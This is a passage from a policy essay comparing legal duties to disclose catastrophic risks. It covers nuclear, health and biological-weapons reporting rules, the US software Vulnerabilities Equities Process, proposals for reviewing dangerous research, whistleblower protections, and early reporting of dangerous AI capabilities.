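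Rehnquist's reading of the statute is reasonable, since Congress had said nothing about hypothetical statements, but it has an odd effect. The Navy has a legal duty to study the danger of nuclear weapons at a particular site, and nobody outside the government can find out whether it has done so. The appeals court's compromise would have given residents information about the hazards, such as how far plutonium might spread after a plane crash, without revealing where the weapons were.

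Other courts have kept the ruling narrow. In 2006 a federal appeals court in California ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not refuse to consider the effects of a terrorist attack on a spent-fuel storage facility at the Diablo Canyon power plant. The commission had argued that it couldn't discuss such attacks in public. The court held that secrecy might change how the commission shared its analysis but didn't excuse it from doing one. The commission then did the analysis and kept the sensitive parts secret, which the court accepted in 2011. Another appeals court had decided in 2009 that the Act didn't cover terrorism at all.

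In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations under the Act, including a provision on classified proposals. Each agency now relies on its own procedures.

### Accidents that cross borders

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after Chernobyl, has about 130 parties. It applies when an accident at a listed type of facility sends, or may send, enough radioactive material across a border to matter for another country's safety. The government responsible must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and keep them informed. The convention doesn't require the government to tell its own public.

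The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has no security exception as such. It covers military reactors, because its list of facilities includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", but the list doesn't include nuclear weapons. States may voluntarily report other accidents, and the five nuclear powers of the time said they would do so for accidents involving their weapons.

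If the treaty had existed in the 1960s, the Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule crashes would all have fallen outside the duty. Even the Kyshtym accident might have fallen outside it, because although waste tanks are on the list, the known contamination stayed inside the Soviet Union.

The cross-border condition also gives a government that wants to hide an accident much of the say over whether it has to report it. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported an accident. A large group of scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Mayak still operates, and Russia denied being the source. Levels in the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report even if the scientists were right.

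In August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range in northern Russia killed at least five nuclear specialists. An American diplomat later said that a reactor had gone critical while a crew was recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea. Russian officials disclosed little, and several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data to the international network for detecting nuclear tests. A missile's reactor probably counts as a reactor wherever it is, but it was again up to Russia to judge whether the release could matter to other countries.

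### Reporting an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. National officials who learn of an urgent outbreak have 48 hours to assess whether it has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread to other countries, or might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If it meets at least two of these criteria, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours, so the WHO should learn of the outbreak within three days of national officials.

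A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are always notifiable under the International Health Regulations. Smallpox was already notifiable in 1971, when the Soviet government did not report the outbreak at Aralsk. The regulations have no security exception. States must share what they know about an unusual health event whatever its origin or source, so the duty covers accidents in weapons laboratories. The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk would have been notifiable under the present rules because it was serious and unexpected.

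The WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. They created a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and told officials to pay particular attention to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause, but they left the reporting deadlines unchanged. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected them in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026, and it is unclear how far the older text still binds it.

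The WHO can't punish a government that reports late. It first learned of COVID-19 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and when it asked China for details on January 1, 2020, China took two days to answer instead of the required one. A government can also suffer for reporting promptly. South Africa announced the omicron variant in November 2021, within days of identifying it, and dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa. The regulations discourage such bans, but the WHO can't punish countries that impose them either. The risk of a ban gives governments a reason to spend longer assessing an outbreak before they report it.

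### Declarations about biology

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to send each other yearly reports called confidence-building measures. Each government should submit its report by April 15, whether or not any incident has occurred. The report should describe the country's high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks and any past weapons programme. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* (2024) tells governments that a late report is much better than none.

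Participation has improved. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), from a newsletter that follows the treaty's meetings, gives 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, when about 60% of the treaty's 189 parties took part. By September 12, 2025, 108 reports had arrived for that year's round, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper on the treaty (2025).

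The head of the unit gave more detail that August in a briefing transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). The unit had received 102 reports for the year by then, only 67 of them by the deadline. About 65% were restricted to other governments, so the public could read roughly 36, fewer than one for every five parties. The number of parties that had never sent a report had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35.

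Governments don't read each other's reports much either. In a survey of about 60 national officials responsible for the treaty, 59% said they hardly or never looked at them, and 7% said they did so regularly. Matthew Shearer and colleagues, who interviewed 53 people about the system, also found doubts that the reports were complete and accurate.

A government can leave something out for security reasons without breaking a legal duty, although no clause permits it to. The Soviet Union submitted reports from 1987 while it was running Biopreparat. The United States left its three secret biodefence projects out of its reports. Nobody checks the contents, and the head of the support unit told delegates that the reports weren't designed to assess compliance.

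Declaration forms have some value. A government that has to fill them in may discover laboratories it didn't know about, and a false entry gives other countries something specific to question later. But a state with an illegal programme has the strongest reason to leave it out, and the system depends entirely on that state's honesty.

Changing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) requires every party to agree. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), negotiators had provisionally accepted about 90% of a report on strengthening the treaty by August 2026. Russia was still pressing them to consider a proposal on military laboratories abroad. The group scheduled its next session for December 7–11.

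### Flaws that the government wants to use

Intelligence agencies look for flaws in software that its makers don't know about. If an agency tells the maker about a flaw, the maker can release a fix for everyone to install. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can use it to break into an enemy's computers, but criminals and foreign spies may find the same flaw and use it to attack hospitals or power stations. American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw.

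The US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) began in secret, under rules dating from 2010. The White House published a charter for it in November 2017, after the government lost control of hacking tools that attackers then used around the world (The Washington Times, 2017). The charter covers whether, how and when the government tells companies about software flaws (Security Today, *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency*, 2017). The National Security Council oversees the process (Defense Daily, *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*).

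An agency must submit any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known. It sends the details to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to object. Disputes go to a board of ten departments and agencies that meets monthly. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government should tell the maker within seven working days where possible. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reconsiders a year later.

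The board considers how many people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage that would do, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, policing and war. It also considers what would happen to American companies and alliances if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public.

A good deal depends on how often somebody else finds the same flaw. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of them in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate at 15% or more, using flaws that people had reported to software makers. If the annual rate is constant, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within five years is

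1 − (1 − annual rate)⁵,

which comes to about 25% on the RAND figure and 56% at a rate of 15%. The two groups studied different kinds of flaw, so both may be roughly right. Neither figure includes theft.

The most harmful known failure of this secrecy resulted from theft. The NSA had a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency had used it for more than five years. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The group published the tool in April. On May 12, a program called WannaCry used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demand ransoms. In England, the attack disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The United States later blamed North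 Korea for the attack.

Secrecy alone doesn't explain the damage WannaCry did, because a patch had been available for two months and most victims hadn't installed it. But if the NSA had disclosed the flaw years earlier, far more machines would probably have been patched, and the stolen tool would have been less useful. Officials have never said publicly whether the flaw went through the equities process.

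The charter also lets a flaw stay outside the process if an agreement with a foreign government or a private company restricts what the United States may do with it. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the technical details.

Published figures are scarce. In 2015 the NSA said that it had released more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how many that was. A 2019 law required the director of national intelligence to report yearly to Congress, with an unclassified count of disclosures. The first count to become public was 39 for fiscal year 2023, including ten flaws that the board had first considered in earlier years. Nobody outside the government knows how many flaws it kept, so the count doesn't show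 how strongly the process favours disclosure.

AI models that find flaws quickly could overwhelm a board that meets once a month. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, criticized the June 2026 executive order on AI for not specifying how such flaws would reach the people who had to repair them. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for receiving and repairing flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before" (White House (2026)). The Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency help manage it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The 2017 charter is still the main public account of the equities process, and no known rule requires an intelligence agency to give Gold Eagle a flaw that the agency wants to use.

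### Where the exceptions matter most

| Rule | Trigger | Who must tell whom | How fast | Security exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on classifying to hide error | Any decision to keep something secret | Agency head tells ISOO of a violation | Promptly | None, but citizens can't enforce the ban directly |
| Aarhus Convention | Imminent threat to health or the environment | Public authority tells people who may be affected | Immediately | Defence and public security, which officials must interpret narrowly |
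| US environmental policy act | Proposal for a major federal action | Agency tells the public | Before acting | Classified parts stay secret |
| Nuclear accident convention | Release that could matter across a border | Government tells affected states | "Forthwith" | Nuclear weapons aren't covered |
| International Health Regulations | Two of four warning signs | Government tells the WHO | 24 hours after assessment | None |
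| Biological declarations | Every year | Government tells other governments | By April 15 | None, but reporting is voluntary in law |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | New flaw that isn't public | Agency tells other agencies, then perhaps the maker | About a week after a decision to disclose | Value for spying, policing or war, and agreements with partners |

The nuclear accident convention has the most damaging gap, because it leaves out the weapons that could cause the worst accidents. An accidental nuclear explosion would be impossible to hide, but only the voluntary promises cover a burning warhead or a damaged bomb lying near a border. The EU's AI Act also leaves out purely military systems. The gap *Weinberger* created in American environmental law is nearly as damaging, because it makes the duty unenforceable at the sites where the Navy might keep nuclear weapons.

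Another problem with the equities process is that the case for keeping a software flaw secret grows with the danger it poses. A flaw in software that almost everybody uses is the most dangerous to leave unrepaired, and also the most useful to spies, because their targets probably use the software too. The agencies that would lose the tool also sit on the board that decides whether to disclose the flaw.

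Removing a security exception doesn't ensure prompt disclosure. The health regulations have none, and governments still report late because they fear lost trade and travel. The Aarhus exception is the least harmful of those in the table, because officials have to justify secrecy in each case. Even so, the Coulport files were released only because a civilian environmental regulator held copies and a commissioner outside the defence ministry had the power to overrule a refusal.

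## Proposals for compulsory disclosure of high-consequence research

Most current disclosure duties begin after something has gone wrong or after an outsider has asked for the right document. Several reformers want earlier disclosure of high-consequence research, meaning research that could itself cause a catastrophe, by accident or through misuse of its results. They would require anyone planning such research to show the plan to someone else before starting, but they disagree about whether that should be an international committee, a federal board, a judge or a group of inspectors with clearances.

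### An international licence for dangerous biology

The most ambitious plan is *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, by Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues (2007) at the University of Maryland. It proposes a compulsory worldwide system for reviewing research on pathogens, including government biodefence research. The Maryland group worried about terrorists, but at least as much about well-meaning scientists whose work could have consequences they can't foresee.

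Under these proposals, a germ's danger would be judged by how easily it spreads and how badly it harms the people it infects. Inhaled anthrax is usually fatal without treatment but rarely passes between people. Smallpox killed about 30% of patients in past outbreaks, and in some outbreaks each patient infected two or three others. The 1918 flu killed only about 4% of patients but spread so easily that 20 to 40 million people died. A project would get stricter review if its methods could make a germ more contagious or more harmful, even if the germ was harmless at first.

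| Level of concern | Examples | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | Making an unlisted germ more virulent | A local committee of at least five, one of them representing the public | 45 days |
| Moderate | Making anthrax more virulent, or turning it into a powder | A national committee of up to 20 | 60 days |
| Extreme | Working with smallpox or the 1918 flu, or helping a germ infect a new species | An international committee of up to 15 | 45 days |

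The ferret experiments with bird flu would probably have gone to the international committee before they began.

A scientist and her laboratory would each need a licence. She would fill in a questionnaire about the project's purpose, methods and risks, and certify that it raised no problem under the Biological Weapons Convention. A committee would ask whether she could get the same result more safely, whether defences against the germ being studied already existed, and how easily somebody could use her results to defeat them. It could approve the project, change it or refuse it.

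Under the proposal by Steinbruner and colleagues, information showing an extreme risk to humanity would have to go to the international body even if a government considered it a security secret, but this duty would cover only facts directly relevant to the risk. The public would see less, because national committees would meet in private and publish a yearly summary. Where necessary, a secret annex would be available to people with clearances and a need to know. The international body would report its decisions to every member government and normally circulate the results, much as the World Health Organization does for smallpox research.

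In rare cases a committee could restrict the details of a project. It would first have to find, among other things, that the details would soon give a weapon-maker a significant new ability, that he couldn't get them elsewhere, and that secrecy wouldn't seriously hamper public health work. Doctors and researchers whose jobs required the details would get them, whatever their nationality.

A scientist who strayed substantially from an approved plan could lose the right to do such work. Steinbruner and colleagues rely on sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force against a government that refused to take part. They also want protection against the reviewers, including rules on misuse of the information and a right for American scientists to appeal to the courts.

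Based on a survey of American journal articles from 2000 to mid-2005, the proposed system would have required review of about 310 facilities and 2,574 researchers, and affected less than 1% of publications on bacteria, viruses and prions. Only 12 of the facilities would have dealt solely with the international committee. But secret programmes rarely publish in journals, so the survey can't measure how much biodefence work the system would have covered.

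The Maryland group argues that biodefence should be included because secret research into possible threats frightens other governments into doing the same. Alibek's belief in a hidden American programme supports this argument. The group admits, however, that security agencies don't accept outside review of this kind, and the United States had rejected a much weaker inspection agreement in 2001. A government could also leave a secret laboratory unreported. The group answers that cheating is easier to notice when everybody else reports routinely. That is plausible for a university, whose staff publish and change jobs, but less so for an organisation like Biopreparat.

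The records would be valuable to an attacker because they would show who was working on the worst pathogens and where. The group built a prototype computer system in which each committee kept its own files, and a higher committee couldn't open a lower one's files without permission. Breaking into one university's server would expose only that university's projects, but breaking into the international server would expose the most dangerous ones.

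### Boards that control American research

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the federal judge Richard Posner suggested that Congress require a board to review every research project in certain fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics. Researchers would have to disclose their plans to the board, which would forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival.

Posner wanted such decisions to rest on costs and benefits, and he tried the method on Brookhaven's collider. It had cost $600 million to build and would cost $130 million a year to run for ten years. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that its results were worth $250 million a year. If a dollar next year is worth 3% less than a dollar today, ten yearly payments of $1 are worth about $8.53 now. The project's net value in millions of dollars is then

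(250 − 130) × 8.53 − 600 ≈ 424.

He then valued human extinction at a loss of $600 trillion, which he thought very conservative, and assumed a one-in-ten-million chance of it each year. That adds an expected loss of $60 million a year:

(250 − 130 − 60) × 8.53 − 600 ≈ −88.

On these figures, the collider was not worth running. But that conclusion holds only if the yearly risk is above about one in 12 million, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. In practice, the board's members would have to decide whose guess to trust.

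Board members might also be too close to the people they judged. According to Johnson, Posner himself objected that every scientist on Brookhaven's review panel either planned to take part in the collider programme or wanted its results for theoretical work. A board on high-energy physics would need members who understood the field, and most of them would have colleagues waiting for the next machine. Adding statisticians and safety engineers would help, because they could question the risk estimate and their careers would not depend on the collider.

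Congress has considered a narrower proposal for biology. In March 2025 Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Risky Research Review Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 854* (2025). It would create an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to The Lobby News' *Risky Research Review Act*, a summary of the House version, the board would review research that someone could misuse to seriously threaten the public, or that could make certain dangerous pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease.

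The Risky Research Review Act would bar federal agencies from funding high-risk research until a board had approved it. If a project already under way looked likely to become high-risk, the laboratory would have to stop and report the change, according to Modern Action's *Risky Research Review Act*, a page that helps people lobby Congress. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding and its eligibility for more, and government employees could face discipline. The bill authorises $30 million a year for the board and requires periodic audits by the Government Accountability Office, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2025, but the full Senate had still not voted on it in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*.

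The board would require scientists to disclose their plans to it, but not to the public. Its power would depend on federal funding, so a company that paid for its own experiments could ignore it. A strict board might push some work towards private funders or countries with looser rules. Its oversight of secret government work would depend largely on whether board members saw the whole proposal or only what the agency chose to show them, and whether they could publish a warning if the agency objected.

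President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, provides for a public report on research that makes a germ or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have significant consequences for society. The order stopped federal funding for such research in China, Iran and countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it in the United States until the White House science office wrote a new policy. An institution that breaks the policy can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

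The order requires a new policy that makes institutions receiving federal money report their dangerous research, including privately funded work as far as the law allows. The government must then publish information about the programmes and grants without compromising national security or legitimate intellectual property. The order doesn't appoint anyone outside the government to check how officials use the security clause, so an agency could classify an experiment and leave it off the list without readers knowing.

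Some biologists fear that a public list would show terrorists which laboratories to rob or which experiments to copy. But the National Institutes of Health already publishes descriptions of the projects it funds, so for those projects the list would mainly add an official label marking them as dangerous. That label would create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The government could reduce this hazard by publishing the purpose of each project, who approved it and how they judged the risk, without naming the strain or the building.

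The science office missed its early September 2025 deadline. Meanwhile, agencies had to apply a broad definition without the policy meant to explain it. By July 2025 the National Institutes of Health had reportedly identified more than 40 projects for suspension, including tuberculosis studies that some of its staff considered safe. A rule that stops ordinary medical research gives scientists a reason to describe their work blandly, which makes the dangerous projects harder to find.

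### Letting a judge decide

Johnson wants ordinary courts to judge government agencies' dangerous experiments. An American who fears such an experiment now has almost no way to get a judge to consider whether the risk is acceptable.

The United States can't be sued unless it consents. The government's lawyers relied on this rule after Walter Wagner asked a San Francisco court in 1999 to stop Brookhaven's collider, which he feared might destroy the Earth. Congress has consented to some kinds of lawsuit, but none quite fits a challenge to a dangerous experiment.

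The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. Congress was thinking of agencies that regulate other people when it wrote the Act, which excludes matters the law leaves to an agency's discretion. Courts disagree about how much that exclusion covers. A bold judge could use the Act to review a risky experiment, but a cautious one could easily find a reason not to.

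The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue for injuries that federal employees cause. It provides only money after the injury, which can't help people who have been killed. It also excludes discretionary decisions, and courts read this exclusion broadly. In 1987 an appeals court used it to reject claims from people exposed to radiation from open-air nuclear tests. In 2012 another court applied it to the use of a winch in a training exercise at Oak Ridge in which a car struck a police bomb technician on the head.

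Under environmental law, a judge can check whether an agency studied a danger carefully but can't decide whether the danger is acceptable. Campaigners who sued to stop the Cassini launch in 1997 lost because NASA had done the required study.

Johnson wants Congress to amend one of the 1946 laws so that anyone could challenge an experiment that plausibly threatened irreversible catastrophe. He thinks judges could also allow such challenges by reading the existing law more generously. Courts have long been able to stop private companies from taking such risks. In 1946, for example, an appeals court stopped a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because a railway ran overhead and a train might derail.

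He argues that a judge can often tell whether a risk study is reliable without mastering the science, by looking at who wrote it, how hurried they were and how new the theory is. In one of his examples, the judge would need only arithmetic. Dar's team wrote that the Brookhaven collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their calculation showed only that the yearly chance of disaster was no higher than one in 500 million. At that rate, the chance of disaster over 500 million years would be about 63%. The collider was due to run for only ten years, so the mistake doesn't show that it was dangerous, but an opposing lawyer could have used it to challenge the study.

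Judges also make mistakes, and a single court order can delay a useful experiment for years. Anyone who dislikes a project can find an expert to describe an unlikely disaster. Johnson would limit such suits to catastrophic and irreversible harms, but judges would still need a way to dismiss fanciful claims before hearing months of evidence about the physics.

Foreign projects are another difficulty. In 2008 Wagner and another plaintiff asked a court in Hawaii to stop American participation in a new collider near Geneva, which they feared might create a black hole. Even if they had won, an order against the US Energy Department wouldn't have shut the collider down.

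Secret projects are even harder to challenge in court, because nobody can sue over an experiment they haven't heard of. The lawsuits over the collider and Cassini were possible because both projects were public. If residents near a secret laboratory learned of a planned test, the government could claim the state secrets privilege, as it did in *Reynolds*, and the judge might never see the risk estimate. Johnson's reform would need a companion rule that let a judge read the estimate in private and appoint a security-cleared expert to criticise it.

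### How independent are reviewers with clearances?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a permanent federal body, already does something like this for US nuclear weapons plants. Congress created it in 1988, after years of accidents and contamination at the Energy Department's sites. The president appoints its five members, who must be safety experts approved by the Senate, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

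The board practises cleared review, in which people with clearances examine secret work without answering to the agency that runs it. Inspectors stationed at the main weapons sites read safety studies and watch operations, and they can ask for classified records. If the board finds a serious problem, it sends a draft recommendation to the energy secretary, who has 30 days to comment. It then publishes the final version, apart from any classified parts, and the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it. If he accepts, he normally has another 90 days to produce a plan. Recommendations about an imminent or severe threat go to the president.

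The board can't order the department to act, but it can embarrass the department. In October 2009 it warned that a fire after an earthquake could release plutonium from the main plutonium building at Los Alamos and expose people outside the site to more than a hundred times the dose in the department's own guideline. The department accepted the board's recommendation, removed flammable material, put plutonium in stronger containers and reinforced the building. The public learned how large the danger was, and the warning contained nothing useful for designing a bomb.

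Officials don't always accept a warning. In a 2019 recommendation, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board said an accident at the Department of Energy's tritium plant in South Carolina could expose many workers to very high doses of radiation. The energy secretary rejected the recommendation, saying the department was already doing enough.

The board's independence has several weak points. The department it inspects grants its staff's security clearances. In 2017 the board's own chairman privately suggested to the White House that it abolish the board. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to information. The board objected, and in 2019 Congress strengthened its right to prompt access. Presidents can also weaken the board by leaving seats empty, and by autumn 2025 it had too few members for a quorum.

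The law also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's work. The board can question the safety of the building where technicians assemble a warhead, but not whether the warhead might go off in a plane crash. The Drell panel reviewed the weapons' safety once, in 1990.

Clearances affect reviewers' independence in less visible ways. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that who may see secrets is largely for the executive branch to decide. In 2025 President Trump revoked the clearances of dozens of former officials, many of them his critics. A retired weapons designer who reviews secret projects may need her clearance for other paid work, which gives her a reason not to annoy the agency. She must also submit anything she writes about the subject to government censors, usually for the rest of her life.

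A review body is more independent if Congress sets its budget, its members serve fixed terms and another agency handles their clearances. It should also be able to publish unclassified findings without permission from the agency it reviews. The Safety Board has some of these protections, and the Los Alamos case suggests they can be enough when the department is willing to listen.

Some officials wanted to go further by having another agency regulate the Energy Department. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, studied the idea in the 1990s. Johnson reports that its task force concluded that outside regulation would remove the department's conflict of interest and increase public confidence, but the plan stalled. The commission could have stopped a dangerous operation by refusing it a licence, whereas the Safety Board could only object. But a regulator that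 depends on the same small group of nuclear engineers as the industry can come to see the industry's problems as its own, and critics have often accused the commission of doing that with commercial reactors.

### Insiders who report a danger

When an agency hides a hazard even from its reviewers, its employees may be the only people who can report it. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian federal employees who reveal "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They can tell a newspaper unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. If it is classified, they generally have to take it to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints. They can also take some classified information to Congress.

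A whistleblower's legal protection can depend on whether a secret is classified or merely withheld. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that his agency was about to take marshals off some long flights to save on hotel bills, just after warning them of a possible hijacking plot. He told a reporter, and the agency reversed the decision within a day. It later fired him for revealing "sensitive security information", a label for unclassified material. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015 because the agency's own regulation, not a statute, prohibited the disclosure. He would not have had this defence if the agency had properly classified the plan.

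The Act's wording is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. In a 2010 case about a police chief who had told a newspaper that her force was short of officers, a federal appeals court said that a danger should be judged by how likely it is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. An employee who reports a one-in-a-million chance of a worldwide disaster can't know beforehand how a judge would weigh the very low likelihood against the extreme severity.

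Intelligence agency employees follow a different procedure. Under a 1998 law, an inspector general who receives an "urgent concern" has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting intelligence director held it back for weeks on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received it after the press reported the dispute. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

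That law also excludes differences of opinion about policy. If an agency has followed its own rules and decided that a risk is acceptable, its lawyers can say that an employee's objection is a difference of opinion rather than an urgent concern. Congress could close this gap by requiring that any credible estimate of catastrophic risk reach the committees, even if nobody has broken the law.

The main federal AI bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in May 2025, covers danger as well as lawbreaking. It would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who tell a regulator, Congress or their own managers that the company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. A company that punished them could have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages, and couldn't use a confidentiality agreement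 to avoid the law. (California's SB 53 already gives some protection to employees who assess catastrophic risks.)

The bill would help a researcher whose company ignored a dangerous test result, but it wouldn't let her reveal classified results. If the NSA's secret benchmarks showed that her company's model could cripple a power grid, she could report that only to people cleared to hear it, even though she might have known about the model's abilities before the agency did.

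### Early warnings about AI

Pistillo and Stix propose an early-reporting scheme that divides the path to a "red line" into zones. A red line is an ability too dangerous to allow without adequate safeguards. A company would report each precursor ability when its own tests first found it, so the scheme doesn't depend on a whistleblower. In a hypothetical example, the red line is a model's ability to break into a well-defended bank's computers unaided. Finding flaws in small programs would be an early precursor, and using several flaws together would be a later one.

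The scheme builds on voluntary promises that leading AI companies made in 2024, which they can break without legal penalty. The companies would have to agree on the red lines and precursors, and national AI safety institutes would share the reports they received with each other.

In late 2024 companies often reported much later than such proposals would require. Pistillo and Stix found that none of the four national or international voluntary codes they examined required reports before a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its safety assessment until August. The European AI Act was stricter, requiring a company to notify officials within two weeks of learning that a model has, or will have, "high impact capabilities".

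An early report gives officials time to prepare, for instance by patching hospital computers before criminals get the model. The report is less useful if the institute can't act on it. The American centre is reportedly barred from publishing, so a company could comply fully with the scheme without the public hearing anything.

Exchanging reports between countries could also worsen a race. A foreign government that reads that a model is one zone short of a red line learns how far ahead the company is. In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, closely matched rivals who learn each other's position cut back on safety. The institutes could avoid some of this by describing the danger and the safeguards that worked, but leaving out the date and the company's name.

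### One secret experiment under three designs

Suppose an American army laboratory plans to start an experiment on September 1, 2027, that would make a bird virus spread between mammals in order to test a vaccine. On March 1, one of its scientists estimates a one-in-100,000 chance that the virus will escape and cause a pandemic that kills 20 million people worldwide, which amounts to 200 expected deaths. The estimate and the experiment's existence are both classified.

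The Maryland system classifies helping a virus infect new species as research of extreme concern. If the laboratory's complete application reached the international committee on April 1, the committee would have to decide by May 16. Up to 15 foreign and American experts would see the estimate and the methods behind it. Every member government would then learn of the decision, including rivals that hadn't known about the experiment. The public would probably learn of it too, unless the committee restricted the details. The committee could refuse permission, and residents of every country would be represented in the decision by someone who didn't work for the US Army.

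Johnson's reform would change nothing in March, because nobody outside the laboratory would know enough to sue. If a newspaper revealed the experiment on August 1, residents could ask a judge within days to stop it temporarily. The government would claim the state secrets privilege. The judge might read the estimate privately and halt the experiment, or might dismiss the case without reading it. Either way, the public would know only what the newspaper had printed and whether the judge had halted the experiment.

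Under the remaining design, a biology board would have the same powers as the nuclear Safety Board. If its inspectors, already working at the laboratory, found the estimate in March, the board would send the defence secretary a draft warning on April 1 and publish an unclassified version on May 1. He would have to accept or reject it by June 15. If he accepted, his plan wouldn't be due until September 13, twelve days after the experiment starts. To have a good chance of stopping the experiment in time, the board would have to call the threat severe and send its warning to the president.

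| Design | Who sees the full estimate | What the public learns | When | Who can stop the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland system | International experts | Probably the project and the decision | About May 16 | The international committee |
| Lawsuits against agencies | Perhaps a judge | What the newspaper printed and the judge's ruling | August, after a leak | The judge |
| Board with clearances | The board and its inspectors | An unclassified warning | May 1 | The defence secretary or the president |

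The board's published warning could say that a government experiment carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic, without naming the virus or the method. The army might object that publishing even this much would reveal a secret programme, but a foreign laboratory could do very little with the information. People in other countries would have four months to protest, but no vote and no right to see more. Only the Maryland system gives foreign governments a formal say, and this is the main reason the United States would be unlikely to join it.

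All of this assumes that the scientist wrote down her estimate. If she hadn't, the board's inspectors might have noticed, but a court would have had no number to examine. On the Maryland questionnaire, she would have been asked for the risks before she was allowed to start.
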